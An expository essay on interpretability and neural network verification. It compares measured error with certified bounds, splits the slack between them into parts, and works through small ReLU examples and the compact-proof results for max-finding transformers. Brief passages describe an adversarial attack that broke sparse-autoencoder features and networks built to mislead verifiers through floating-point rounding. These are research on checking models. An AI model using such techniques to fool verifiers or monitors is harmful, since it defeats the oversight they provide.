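# What the gap between measured error and provable bounds reveals about unexplained mechanisms in neural networks

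## Two ways to check an explanation of a neural network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in terms simple enough for a person to follow. They can check an explanation in two ways. They can run the network many times and measure how far it departs from what the explanation predicts, or they can prove mathematically that the departure never exceeds some limit. The proven limit is usually well above the largest departure anyone has measured. Some interpretability researchers take this gap as a sign that the explanation is missing something. Researchers in neural network verification, who prove safety properties of networks without trying to explain how the networks work, find the same kind of gap and know of other causes for it.

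### Networks and explanations

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the nonlinear functions, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. With ReLUs, the network consists of many linear pieces, and which piece applies to an input depends on which neurons have positive sums.

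Most language models are transformers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes a transformer as a stack of blocks that keep adding updates to a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each block adds one update from its attention heads and one from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network of the kind just described that works on each token separately. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a score against every token it can attend to, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the information it takes from those tokens. The head uses one set of weight matrices to compute the scores and another to determine what information it passes on.

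A mechanistic explanation is a claim about what a network's parts do. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small one-head transformers trained to report the largest of four whole numbers. It explains that the head gives far more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Anyone can compare this explanation with the weights by looking at whether the attention scores rise with the size of the number and whether attending to a 50 favours the answer 50.

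The explanation describes how the network gets its answers, not just whether they are right. A network that sorted the four numbers and took the last would give the same answers using a different algorithm. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses sorting as its example because many different algorithms sort a list equally well. A simplified stand-in might use a different algorithm from the original, which Olah calls the problem of mechanistic faithfulness.

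### Measuring the departure

The simplest measurement is to run the network on a sample of inputs and record how far it departs from the explanation. The average error in the sample is an estimate of the true average and may be too high or too low, but the largest error in the sample can only match or underestimate the true worst case.

Most interpretability work also intervenes on the network. In an ablation, researchers switch off the parts that the explanation leaves out and check whether the behaviour persists. *MechRL* (2026) does this with GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, which it treats as a graph of 144 attention heads and twelve MLP layers joined by roughly 32,000 edges. A circuit is a subset of this graph that is supposed to perform a given task, and it counts as faithful if overwriting everything else barely changes the model's prediction. For the transformers that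 output the largest number, the explanation gives no role to the order of the numbers, so Gross and colleagues set the part of the attention scores that depends on position to zero. Average accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

The tester has to choose a replacement value for each missing part, such as zero, the part's average value, or its value on a different prompt. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) reports the criticism that zero is arbitrary, because the rest of the network may never have received that value in training. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats this kind of score as an average over a chosen population of interventions, so a good score applies only to that population.

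Instead of removing parts, researchers can replace them with something easier to read. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activity at some point in the network from a small number of active "features", each of which ideally stands for one recognisable concept. A transcoder does the same for the output of an MLP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, swapped all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model for transcoder features and found that the result agreed with the original on the most likely next token for half of the test prompts. (They had left out the prompts where the original was very confident, so the figure is for the harder cases.)

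A finer score compares losses, the loss being the quantity that training reduces. Write L for the original model's loss, L₀ for its loss with the layer deleted, and L′ for its loss with the replacement in that layer. The fraction of loss recovered is

1 − (L′ − L) / (L₀ − L),

which equals 1 if the replacement costs nothing and 0 if it does as badly as deletion. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this score for crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on many layers at once. In a small story-writing model the score fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last.

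All of these measurements take inputs as they come, whereas an adversarial attack searches for inputs that make the error large. The standard method, projected gradient descent, starts at a permitted input and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the error fastest, moving back inside the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. It is usually run from many starting points. Ladner and Althoff used this method to attack a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B, using a sentence that asks how someone could "culture" a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight strongest features on the word "culture" concerned biology. The attack searched the region spanned by the model's activations when a single word is swapped for a synonym, and it found a point where all four had dropped out of the top eight. This shows that the interpretation is fragile in that region,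 but not that a user could type a sentence that breaks it, because the point lies between the activations of real sentences and may not match those of any sentence.

### Proving a bound

A proof has to cover every input in some set, including those that nobody tries. The verification problem is to determine whether any input in a permitted set leads a network to an output in a forbidden set. A verifier is a program that tries to solve this problem.

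A network with two neurons is enough to show how a proof can go. Let

f(x) = ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(2x), for x between −1 and 1,

and suppose that someone offers the crude explanation that f always outputs zero. To bound the error of this explanation, push the whole range of inputs through the network at once. The first sum lies between −1 and 3, so the first neuron outputs something between 0 and 3. The second sum lies between −2 and 2, so the second neuron outputs something between 0 and 2. The difference must lie between −2 and 3, and the explanation is therefore never wrong by more than 3. That number is a certified bound.

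The true worst-case error is 1. The network's output is 0 below x = −0.5, rises to 1 at x = 0, and stays there because both neurons then grow at the same rate. The bound exceeds the true error by 2, and this excess is called slack. It arises because the calculation allows the first neuron to equal 3 while the second equals 0, which no single x produces. Replacing the exact set of possible values with a larger set that is easier to compute with is called relaxation.

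People judge verifiers by two properties, soundness and completeness, and the toy network illustrates both. A sound verifier never certifies a false statement. The range calculation is sound, so however crude it is, it will never certify that f stays below 0.5. A complete verifier can settle every question, given enough time. The range calculation is incomplete, since it cannot confirm the true statement that f never exceeds 1. A program that cut the inputs at −0.5 and 0 and treated each straight piece exactly would confirm it. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) makes the same distinction, saying that complete methods compute the exact range of outputs, while incomplete ones use relaxation to compute outer limits with less computation. The amount of computation matters because the verification problem is NP-hard, so no known method settles every case in a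 time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. Ladner and Althoff note that verifiers for large networks are usually sound and incomplete.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual competition. A tool earns ten points for either a proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for leaving the question open, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. One entrant, SobolBox, searches for the network's extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports a property as proved if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer rightly calls these results high-confidence but unsound, because the search could have missed an extreme that breaks the property.

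Verifiers that are sound in theory can also fail in practice. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trained 26 networks to contain 206 counterexamples that attacks would not find, and exposed bugs in several leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) describe a more fundamental problem in *No Soundness in the Real World*. Verification assumes exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, and the rounding depends on the machine and the order of operations. They built networks that exploit this and misled every verifier they tested. A certified bound therefore holds for the mathematical network, and showing that it also holds for the deployed one requires a further argument.

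Verifiers can check explanations as well as safety properties. Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs over a whole region of inputs. They tested this on small image-recognition networks and compared it with a baseline that accepted a circuit if it agreed with the network on sampled inputs. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits that passed the sampling test agreed with the network throughout the region. All the circuits selected by proof did, and they were only slightly larger. On one dataset, though, finding such a circuit took about fifty minutes, compared with a quarter of a second by sampling.

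If a network has a finite number of possible inputs, running it on every one of them is a proof with no slack. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross, the lead author of the work on the largest-number transformers, told Filan that this takes about a minute for four numbers, but for twenty it would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4. At the other extreme, proving that a network's accuracy is at least 0% requires no computation. A bound is called vacuous if it is no better than what holds without looking at the network. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features*, current crosscoders yield only vacuous bounds for a full language model, although the bounds within a single MLP layer are not vacuous.

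### A worst case from two sides

An attack that finds an input with error 0.4 shows that the worst-case error is at least 0.4. A proof that the error never exceeds 3 shows that it is at most 3. More searching can only raise the first number and better proofs can only lower the second, so the truth always lies between them:

measured error ≤ true error ≤ certified bound.

Ladner and Althoff used both a verifier and attacks to check replacement networks for GPT-2, one layer at a time. In the first layers, for a typical sentence, they could prove that every coordinate of the residual stream differed from its reconstruction by less than 1. The certified bound rose in later layers. This might have been only because the verifier's bound was looser there, but the errors found by attack also rose, and those are errors the replacement networks actually make.

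For scores where higher is better, proof gives the lower bound and testing gives the upper bound. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a verifier proves the prediction correct under every allowed perturbation. Ladner and colleagues report an image classifier that was right on 83.54% of unaltered test images. When each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved the prediction correct for 66.04% of the images and reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 6.58%. The rest were either misclassified before any change or had a counterexample. The classifier's true accuracy under attack is therefore unknown but lies between 66.04% and 72.62%.

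The largest error found by testing sometimes matches the provable bound. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves claims about attention heads under small changes to the input. An attack with 200 restarts of 500 steps each found perturbations that matched its certified bounds, so those bounds had no slack. More often a wide gap remains, and because the true error is unknown, we can observe only the total gap. A tester who had tried the two-neuron network only at x = −0.3 would have measured an error of 0.4 and seen a gap of 2.6, of which 2 is slack in the bound and 0.6 comes from a poor search. That gap appears even though the network is fully understood. In a large network, where much of the mechanism may be unknown, it is harder to tell what such a gap is evidence of.

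## What the slack is made of

Slack is the certified bound minus the true error. Call the certified bound U, the true error E and the measured error M. The slack is then U − E, while the gap that anyone can observe is U − M. Separating the causes of that gap takes one more quantity, which depends on the proof budget, meaning how much computation a proof may take to check. Let B be the lowest bound that any valid proof could establish within the budget. For a worst-case error,

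U − M = (U − B) + (B − E) + (E − M).

The difference U − B is a shortfall in proof search, because a better proof would fit the budget but nobody has found it. B − E is the unavoidable slack, which remains even with the best proof that fits. E − M is a shortfall in the search for bad inputs, because some input causes a larger error than any the testers tried. None of these differences can be negative if the proof is sound and fits the budget.

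The two-neuron network of the previous section had a certified bound of 3, a true error of 1 and a measured error of 0.4. A budget large enough to treat each of its straight pieces exactly lowers B to 1, which equals the true error. The unavoidable slack is then zero, and both units of slack come from the shortfall in proof search.

### What each part can reveal

For a given budget, only the unavoidable slack is a property of the network itself. The other two parts depend on how well people searched. If the unavoidable slack is large, no proof within that budget can account closely for the network's behaviour. This is evidence about the mechanism. The behaviour may depend on many separate details that a short proof has no room to check.

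A shortfall in proof search is harder to interpret. It may come from a lack of understanding, if someone missed a pattern in the weights that would make a short, tight proof possible. But someone who understands the mechanism perfectly can get the same shortfall by using a clumsy calculation, such as the range calculation for the two-neuron network. We can't tell which happened from the size of the shortfall.

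Researchers rarely know B or E, so they usually cannot calculate the three parts, but they can change the proof while keeping everything else fixed. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) compared several verifiers with the same attack on the same image classifiers, over a range of perturbation sizes. On the largest network, the bounds from an established verifier, α-CROWN, worsened rapidly as the perturbations grew, while the new method's bounds stayed much closer to the attack's results. The network and the attack were the same for both verifiers, so the difference between their gaps came entirely from the proofs.

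In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied proofs that a classifier keeps its answer under any perturbation up to a given size. They computed the largest size that can be proved by relaxing each neuron on its own, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The result was barely larger than the size proved by an existing method that needs less computation, so searching harder within this family of proofs would have gained little. The smallest perturbation with which an attack succeeded was still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the best size proved.

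The rest of that gap may have been avoidable, because other kinds of proof exist. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) used tighter inequalities than the usual relaxation of a single ReLU and verified substantially more. A limit on one family of proofs can therefore overstate B but not understate it.

### When the error is an average

When the measure is accuracy, error means 1 minus accuracy. If a network's true accuracy is s and a proof guarantees at least b, the true error is 1 − s, the certified bound on the error is 1 − b, and the slack is the difference, s − b. For example, if the network is right on 96% of inputs and the proof guarantees 50%, the slack is 46 percentage points. Gross and colleagues instead report the ratio b/s, which would be 0.52 here and equals 1 when there is no slack.

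When M is the average error on a random sample, the last part of the split, E − M, can be negative, because a sample's average can fall on either side of the true average. With n independent random inputs, the typical size of E − M is the standard deviation of the error on a single input divided by √n. For a network that is wrong on 4% of inputs, 10,000 random inputs give an estimate that is typically within about 0.2 percentage points of the truth. Almost all of a large observed gap is then slack, and the tester can establish this without knowing anything about the network.

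Testing random inputs does not reliably reveal a network's worst-case error. If one input in a billion causes a disastrous error, 10,000 random inputs have about one chance in 100,000 of including such an input.

Sampling also struggles to estimate averages very close to zero. *Competing with sampling*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, gives an example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating that directly would take roughly 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate them separately with about three million samples in total. Ordinary testing would report a rate of zero, which has a tiny absolute error but is useless to anyone who needs to know whether the rate is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹⁸.

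### Why slack needs a budget

With enough compute, brute force can eliminate the slack by running the network on every possible input. Such a proof treats the network as a black box and would work equally well for a network that had memorised every answer, so it doesn't explain how the network works.

Partial checking is just as uninformative and takes less compute. Gross described it to Filan as the baseline for a proof with "no understanding". If we run the network on half of the inputs, choosing ones that it gets right, its accuracy must be at least 50%, even if it fails on all the others. The guaranteed accuracy rises linearly with the number of inputs checked until it reaches the true accuracy. For the network that is right on 96% of inputs, checking a fraction p of all inputs leaves slack of 0.96 − p, which reaches zero at p = 0.96.

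This baseline assumes that the prover already knows which inputs the network gets right. The assumption is fair because the budget covers only the time needed to check a proof, not the time needed to find it. A list of well-chosen inputs is a free hint, and so is an explanation that took researchers months to work out. (The length of a proof also depends on the formal system it is written in. Gross and colleagues accept any system in which checking time grows in proportion to length.)

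An insight is useful if it gives a tighter bound than the straight line for the same amount of checking. Even a modest insight can do this. Gross suggested that a language model probably treats two capitalisations of the same word alike in almost all cases. A proof that established this with little computation could cover both inputs with little more checking than one requires. When he looks for a proof, he first chooses how many steps it may take, for example a number proportional to the cube of the vocabulary size. He then works out which groups of inputs the proof can treat separately within that limit.

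ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives a small example of an insight that beats the baseline by a wide margin. A circuit of 15 AND and OR gates, with some NOT gates between them, takes eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs "true". Brute force confirms this by checking all 256 input combinations. But the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, and the final gate joins them with an OR, so one half is always true and so is the output. Confirming this structure means comparing 7 pairs of gates and 15 pairs of connections and looking at the final gate, which is about as much work as running the circuit once or twice. Those runs alone would prove the output for less than 1% of the combinations.

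Checking inputs one at a time does not steadily tighten a bound on worst-case error. If nothing connects one input to another, a single unchecked input could have the largest possible error, so the bound stays vacuous until every input is checked. Tightening it sooner requires a fact that covers many inputs at once, though that fact may be as general as a limit on how fast the output can change.

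Filan proposed grading interpretability by plotting proved accuracy against proof length. The area between the straight line and the proofs found so far would count as progress, and the area between those proofs and the true accuracy as remaining work. Gross objected that much of the second area is probably out of reach. He thinks that with a budget of one run of the network, the best possible proof checks one input. He would compare each proof with the best possible proof of the same length, which in the notation above means measuring from B rather than E.

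For average errors, sampling is a tougher standard than partial checking, though it proves nothing. Suppose an estimator starts from a guess that a network's average output is 0, runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs, and gets an output of 1 every time. If it can't explain why, ARC holds that it should report 100/2ⁿ, counting only the inputs it has checked. Sampling would report 1. ARC conjectures that a complete explanation always lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling with the same computation, so an estimator that does worse must have an incomplete explanation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) showed that calculating how each layer transforms the distribution of inputs can outperform sampling for wide networks with random weights. These methods produce estimates without guarantees, so they have error but no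 slack.

### One network, three tight proofs

Having no slack does not prove understanding, even when the proof is short. Consider the network

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

The network f computes the absolute value of x. One neuron passes positive inputs through, and the other reverses the sign of negative ones. If the crude explanation is again that f always outputs zero, the true worst-case error is f's largest output, which is 1. Each neuron outputs something between 0 and 1, so bounding them separately gives a certified bound of 2 and a slack of 1.

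Someone who knows how the network works can remove the slack by pointing out that x and −x cannot both be positive, so the two neurons are never both on. At most one neuron therefore contributes to the output, and it contributes at most 1.

A verifier can get the same bound by splitting the inputs at 0. When x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the first outputs 0 and the second at most 1. The bound is 1 in each case.

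It is also possible to get there with straight lines. If the sum z entering a ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the output never rises above the line

u(z − l) / (u − l),

which joins its values at the two ends of the range. Salman and colleagues use this line in the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU. Here the upper line for the first neuron is (x + 1)/2 and the one for the second is (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to exactly 1 for every x, so the output cannot exceed 1.

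All three proofs have zero slack, but only one states a fact about how this network works, namely that the neurons are never both on. The proof that splits the inputs is a small version of brute force. Someone who read both cases would notice that a different neuron is off in each and could infer that they are never both on, but the bound holds whether or not anyone does.

The proof with lines does not contain the fact that the two neurons are never on together. At x = 0 it allows both neurons to output 1/2, although both actually output 0. The bound is still right because the terms in x cancel. This cancellation depends on the neurons having opposite weights, so one could argue that the proof uses a little of the network's structure. But a verifier draws such lines for every unstable neuron (one that may be on or off within the set of inputs) without checking for any relation between neurons.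 A tighter limit on computation would not exclude this proof either, since it takes about as much computation as the range calculation.

The same method is less successful on the previous section's network, ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(2x). The first neuron's output is at most 1.5x + 1.5, and the second neuron's output is at least 0 and at least 2x. The resulting upper bound on the difference is largest at x = 0, where it equals 1.5. The true maximum is 1, so the slack is 0.5. A reader can understand both networks equally well, but the method leaves slack only in this one.

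### Loose bounds, wrong explanations and small samples

The tight proofs show that "f always outputs zero", as an explanation of the absolute-value network, is wrong by exactly 1 in the worst case. An explanation with a large true error is unfaithful, and a tighter proof does not make it more faithful.

Now suppose someone gives the correct explanation, that f(x) equals |x|, which has a true error of zero. A crude verifier might bound f between 0 and 2 and |x| between 0 and 1, and so prove only that they never differ by more than 2. The correct explanation then has a slack of 2, while the wrong one, which has a better proof, has none. Ranking the two explanations by slack or by certified bound would favor the wrong one.

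A bound can even be perfectly tight because the explanation ignores the network. Ladner and Althoff imagine a replacement network whose active features are always the same, whatever the original model does. A verifier could prove, with no slack, that no change of wording alters those features, and we would still learn nothing about the model from them. So they also bound the difference between the replacement's output and the original's, and say that stable features mean little unless the two outputs match.

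Slack also differs from statistical uncertainty, which shrinks with more data. If a tester tries 100 random inputs and finds errors on 10 of them, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from 4% to 16%. With 10,000 inputs and the same share of errors, it runs from 9.4% to 10.6%. The interval's width does not indicate whether the mechanism is simple, complicated or unknown. If a proof guarantees only that the error rate is below 60%, the bound has about 50 percentage points of slack, and further testing will confirm that figure but not reduce it. The upper end of a confidence interval also cannot replace a certified bound, because some such intervals miss the true value.

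### When the bound is below the measured error

A valid proof cannot put the worst-case error below an observed error. If a proof appears to do so, either it is unsound or it and the measurement concern different things. In an unsound proof, the mistake may be in the mathematics or in the verifier's code, where SoundnessBench found several bugs. If the proof tracks ranges of values through the network, the input that produced the observed error helps to locate the mistake. Someone can run the network on that input layer by layer and look for the first value outside its claimed range.

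If every value stays within its range, a mismatch between the test and the bound is more likely. The tester may have used inputs outside the permitted set, or compared a worst case with a bound on an average. With averages, the excess may also be due to chance, because a random sample can have a higher average error than the population it came from. A small excess over a tight bound may then disappear when the tester collects more data.

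Rounding, which most proofs ignore, causes a subtler mismatch. Gross and colleagues describe how to correct for it but leave the calculation of the corrections to future work. Suppose their program, which itself rounds, reports an accuracy of at least b. If rounding can shift the program's result by at most ε and the network's accuracy by at most ε′, then the network that people actually run is guaranteed an accuracy of at least b − ε − ε′. Each correction would add to the certified error, and hence to the slack, for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

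## The argument that slack reveals missing understanding

If an explanation of a network yields only a loose bound, Gross and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanation is incomplete. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. A short proof cannot examine everything in the network, so it has to assume the worst about whatever it leaves unexplained.
2. A true fact about the network's structure rules out some of these worst cases, which tightens the bound.
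3. Among proofs of the same length, the remaining slack therefore reflects the facts that nobody has found yet.

A pessimal ablation assumes the worst by replacing the unexplained parts of a network with the values that hurt performance most. If the network would still give the right answer with those values, this proves that it gives the right answer whatever the unexplained parts do.

A proof can avoid worst-case assumptions about a part of the network it does not explain by calculating exactly what that part does. Gross and colleagues do this with the matrices that copy a number from the input to the output. They found no way to bound the effect of these matrices with less computation, partly because they do not understand how the copying works in detail, so every one of their proofs multiplies the matrices out. This takes more computation but adds no slack. A missing explanation loosens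 the bound only when the limit on computation rules out an exact calculation.

### A network that finds the largest number

To test the argument, Gross and colleagues trained 151 of their largest-number transformers from different random starting points. Each network has a single layer and no MLP, and it represents each number as a vector of length 32. The four numbers in each list lie between 0 and 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Training used 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the total, and the networks reached an average accuracy of 99.92% on all possible lists.

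The network scores each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. The input affects the scores through two paths. The attention head contributes a weighted average of what it copies from the four numbers, and a direct path carries the last number in the list to the output.

As the first section described, the explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The weights support this explanation. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The attention scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head could attend to. The rows are almost identical, so the table is close to rank one, meaning that a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row reproduces nearly all of it. The table's singular values measure the strength of the rank-one pieces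 that add up to it. The largest is about 7,800 and the next is about 13. Copying is reliable for numbers above 6 or so, and only about 0.01% of lists are made up entirely of smaller numbers. The direct path and the order of the numbers hardly affect the answer.

### Checking a few lists in place of many

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies. One uses brute force, one requires computation that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (64 numbers), and 100 are variants of a "sub-cubic" proof that requires less computation. In each strategy, a handwritten argument shows that a certain calculation gives a valid lower bound on accuracy for any weights, and a program then carries out the calculation on a particular network. The researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

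The brute-force proof, which runs the network on every list, takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and has no slack.

The cubic proof relies on the fact that the head outputs a weighted average, which can never exceed the largest value being averaged. Used crudely, this fact gives a proved accuracy of 0%, because the worst conceivable average gives no weight to the largest number in the list. Gross and colleagues prove a more careful version. For example, in the list 5, 12, 40, 20, the largest number is 40 and the last is 20. If the network is right on 5, 5, 40, 20 and on 12, 12, 40, 20, even with the first three numbers in the worst possible order, then it is also right on the original list. They call lists like these two "pure", meaning that they contain at most one other number, possibly repeated, besides the largest and the last.

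There are 40 numbers below 40, so the proof needs only 40 checks of this kind. If the network passes them all, it must be right on all 3 × 40² = 4,800 lists that end in 20 and have one 40 and two smaller numbers in the first three places. The total number of checks grows with the cube of the vocabulary size because each check combines a largest number, a last number and one other.

The cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.31%. Its slack of 4.6 percentage points comes partly from assuming the worst order for every list and partly from combining harmful effects that no single list produces. Gross told Filan that this step requires only one insight, that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number. The proof counts everything else the network does as error.

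A proof much shorter than this cannot check every combination of three numbers. The sub-cubic proofs avoid doing so by using how steeply attention rises with the size of a number. A number four below the largest gets less than 1% as much attention as the largest, so it matters little which small number it is. The proofs therefore treat all numbers that are at least some gap below the largest, typically one to five, as a single case. They assume the most harmful attention and the most harmful copied content found anywhere among those numbers, even if the two belong to different numbers. They count a list as a failure if it contains a smaller number within the gap, which is true of about 6.9% of lists in the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely. They also find the most harmful last number for the direct path once and reuse it, instead of pairing every last number with every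 largest number.

These savings reduce the cost to about 2²¹ operations, one-sixteenth of the cubic proof's, and the guaranteed accuracy drops to 70.2%.

### The mean+diff trick

The sub-cubic bound would be far worse without what Gross and colleagues call the "mean+diff trick". In a simplified form, let f(x, y) be how much the direct path favours a wrong answer y when the last number is x. Let g(y, z) be how much the attention head favours y over the right answer when the largest number is z. The network is right if f(x, y) + g(y, z) is negative for every wrong answer y. Checking every combination of x, y and z takes cubic time. It is faster to find the largest value of each function separately and add them, but the two values may come from different wrong answers.

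The trick is to average f over all the last numbers first. Write m(y) for that average. Then

f(x, y) + g(y, z) = [m(y) + g(y, z)] + [f(x, y) − m(y)],

and the largest value of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the largest values of its parts, so

max (f + g) ≤ max [m(y) + g(y, z)] + max [f(x, y) − m(y)].

Each bracket depends on only two of the three variables, so the cost stays low.

Suppose there are two wrong answers, A and B. The direct path adds 0 to A's margin over the correct answer and 10 to B's, give or take 0.1 depending on the last number. The attention head adds −1 to A's margin and −11 to B's. The largest total margin is therefore 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so the network is always right. Taking the maxima separately gives 10.1 − 1 = 9.1, which is too high to prove this because it combines the direct path's value for B with the head's value for A. With the trick, the first bracket is −1 for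 both answers and the second is at most 0.1, which gives the exact bound of −0.9.

The inequality holds for any network, but it helps only if f barely depends on x. In that case, the bound exceeds the true maximum by at most twice the largest deviation from the average. When f varies a lot, the trick can make the bound worse. The trick uses the fact that the direct path in these networks mostly adds a slight preference for large answers, almost regardless of the last number.

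Gross and colleagues ran the sub-cubic proof on the same 151 networks with and without the trick. Both versions took about 2²¹ operations, but the guaranteed accuracy fell from 70.2% to 34.9% without the trick. This is their best evidence that structural facts reduce slack, since neither the networks nor the amount of computation changed. In the terms of the previous section, the extra 35 points of slack were a shortfall in proof search, because a better proof, which used a fact about the network, existed within the same amount of computation.

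The table gives averages over the 151 networks. The slack is the difference from the average true accuracy, and the next subsection explains the measure in the last column. The low-rank proofs replace a table of scores with one or two simple pieces and bound the remainder. "Max row-diff" is one way to bound this remainder.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Slack (points) | Unexplained dimensions |
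|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 0 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 | 4.6 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 29.7 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 65.0 | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention scores | 2²² | 0.675 | 32.4 | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path | 2²¹ | 0.633 | 36.6 | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank direct path without max row-diff | 2²¹ | 0.0000034 | 99.9 | 2¹³ |

Gross and colleagues also ran the proofs on 604 other networks, trained on longer lists or a larger vocabulary. The cubic proof took less than two minutes, whereas they estimate that brute force on lists of twenty numbers would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. Gross's spoken comparison with the training of GPT-4, quoted earlier, therefore vastly understated the computation that brute force would need.

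| Numbers in list | Vocabulary | Cubic | Sub-cubic | Sub-cubic without mean+diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.953 | 0.702 | 0.349 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.941 | 0.705 | 0.405 |
| 10 | 64 | 0.914 | 0.674 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 128 | 0.882 | 0.622 | 0.390 |
| 20 | 64 | 0.884 | 0.561 | 0.486 |

The proofs carry over well, but these numbers are evidence against treating slack as a count of missing facts. The trick removes 35 percentage points of slack for lists of four but only 7.5 for lists of twenty. The sub-cubic slack grows from about 30 points to about 43, although the explanation is the same for both networks and they are almost equally accurate. How much slack a fact removes depends on the other worst cases in the proof, so the same gap in understanding can add a lot of slack in one network and little in another.

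### Counting what a proof leaves unexplained

Gross and colleagues define a measure called unexplained dimensionality to compare how much understanding different proofs contain. For each proof, they divide the network into white boxes, whose structure the proof uses, and black boxes, which the proof only evaluates. The unexplained dimensionality of a black box is how many numbers it takes to specify its outputs for all possible inputs. For example, a black box that assigns two real numbers to each of 64 inputs has an unexplained dimensionality of 2 × 64 = 128. A proof's unexplained dimensionality is the sum over its black boxes.

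Brute force treats the entire network as a black box that assigns 64 scores to each of the 64⁴ lists, which makes 64⁵, or 2³⁰, dimensions. The cubic proof splits the network into three tables with 64 × 64 entries each and two tables for position with 64 × 4 entries each. The total is 12,800 entries, roughly consistent with the 2¹⁴ that Gross and colleagues report.

Across the paper's proof strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter, which fits the idea that a short proof needs understanding. But the number of unexplained dimensions is a poor guide to slack. Nearly all of the drop in that number comes in the step from brute force to the cubic proof, which uses very little of the explanation. The sub-cubic proof has about 2¹³ unexplained dimensions with or without the mean+diff trick, although the trick doubles the guaranteed accuracy. The measure is a count of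 the values a proof has to look up, so it doesn't reflect facts about those values, such as that they hardly vary.

When all the strategies are pooled, the proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues describe this as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Within each class of proofs, a more faithful explanation goes with a tighter bound. But the proofs that use more understanding are also much shorter, and a shorter account of a network usually loses more detail. Comparing slack across proofs of different lengths therefore confuses the quality of an explanation with how compressed it is, so the argument applies only at a fixed length.

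### Do more faithful explanations give tighter bounds?

Gross and colleagues used the natural variation among their networks to run a test at a roughly fixed proof length. Several of their sub-cubic proofs approximate the table of attention scores as rank one and assume the worst case for the remainder. The approximation is more accurate when the table's largest singular value is much larger than its second largest. The ratio between the two averages 620 across the networks, with a standard deviation of 130.

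Gross and colleagues found that the bounds were tighter in networks with a higher ratio. The trend was clearest for one group of strategies, where the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound (R² = 0.41). The fitted line was

b/s = 0.00020 × (ratio) + 0.44,

where b is the guaranteed accuracy and s the true accuracy. In the networks with longer lists or a larger vocabulary, R² for the same strategies ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

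The effect is modest. By the fitted line, a network one standard deviation above the average has a bound only about 2.6 percentage points tighter. The relationship is also partly built in. One way these proofs can bound the remainder is by √2 times its largest singular value, so a smaller remainder loosens the bound less almost by definition. The test confirms that bounds are tighter when the simplification fits better, but it does not show that someone could infer from a loose bound which fact was missing, or that any was.

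### Rival explanations of the same networks

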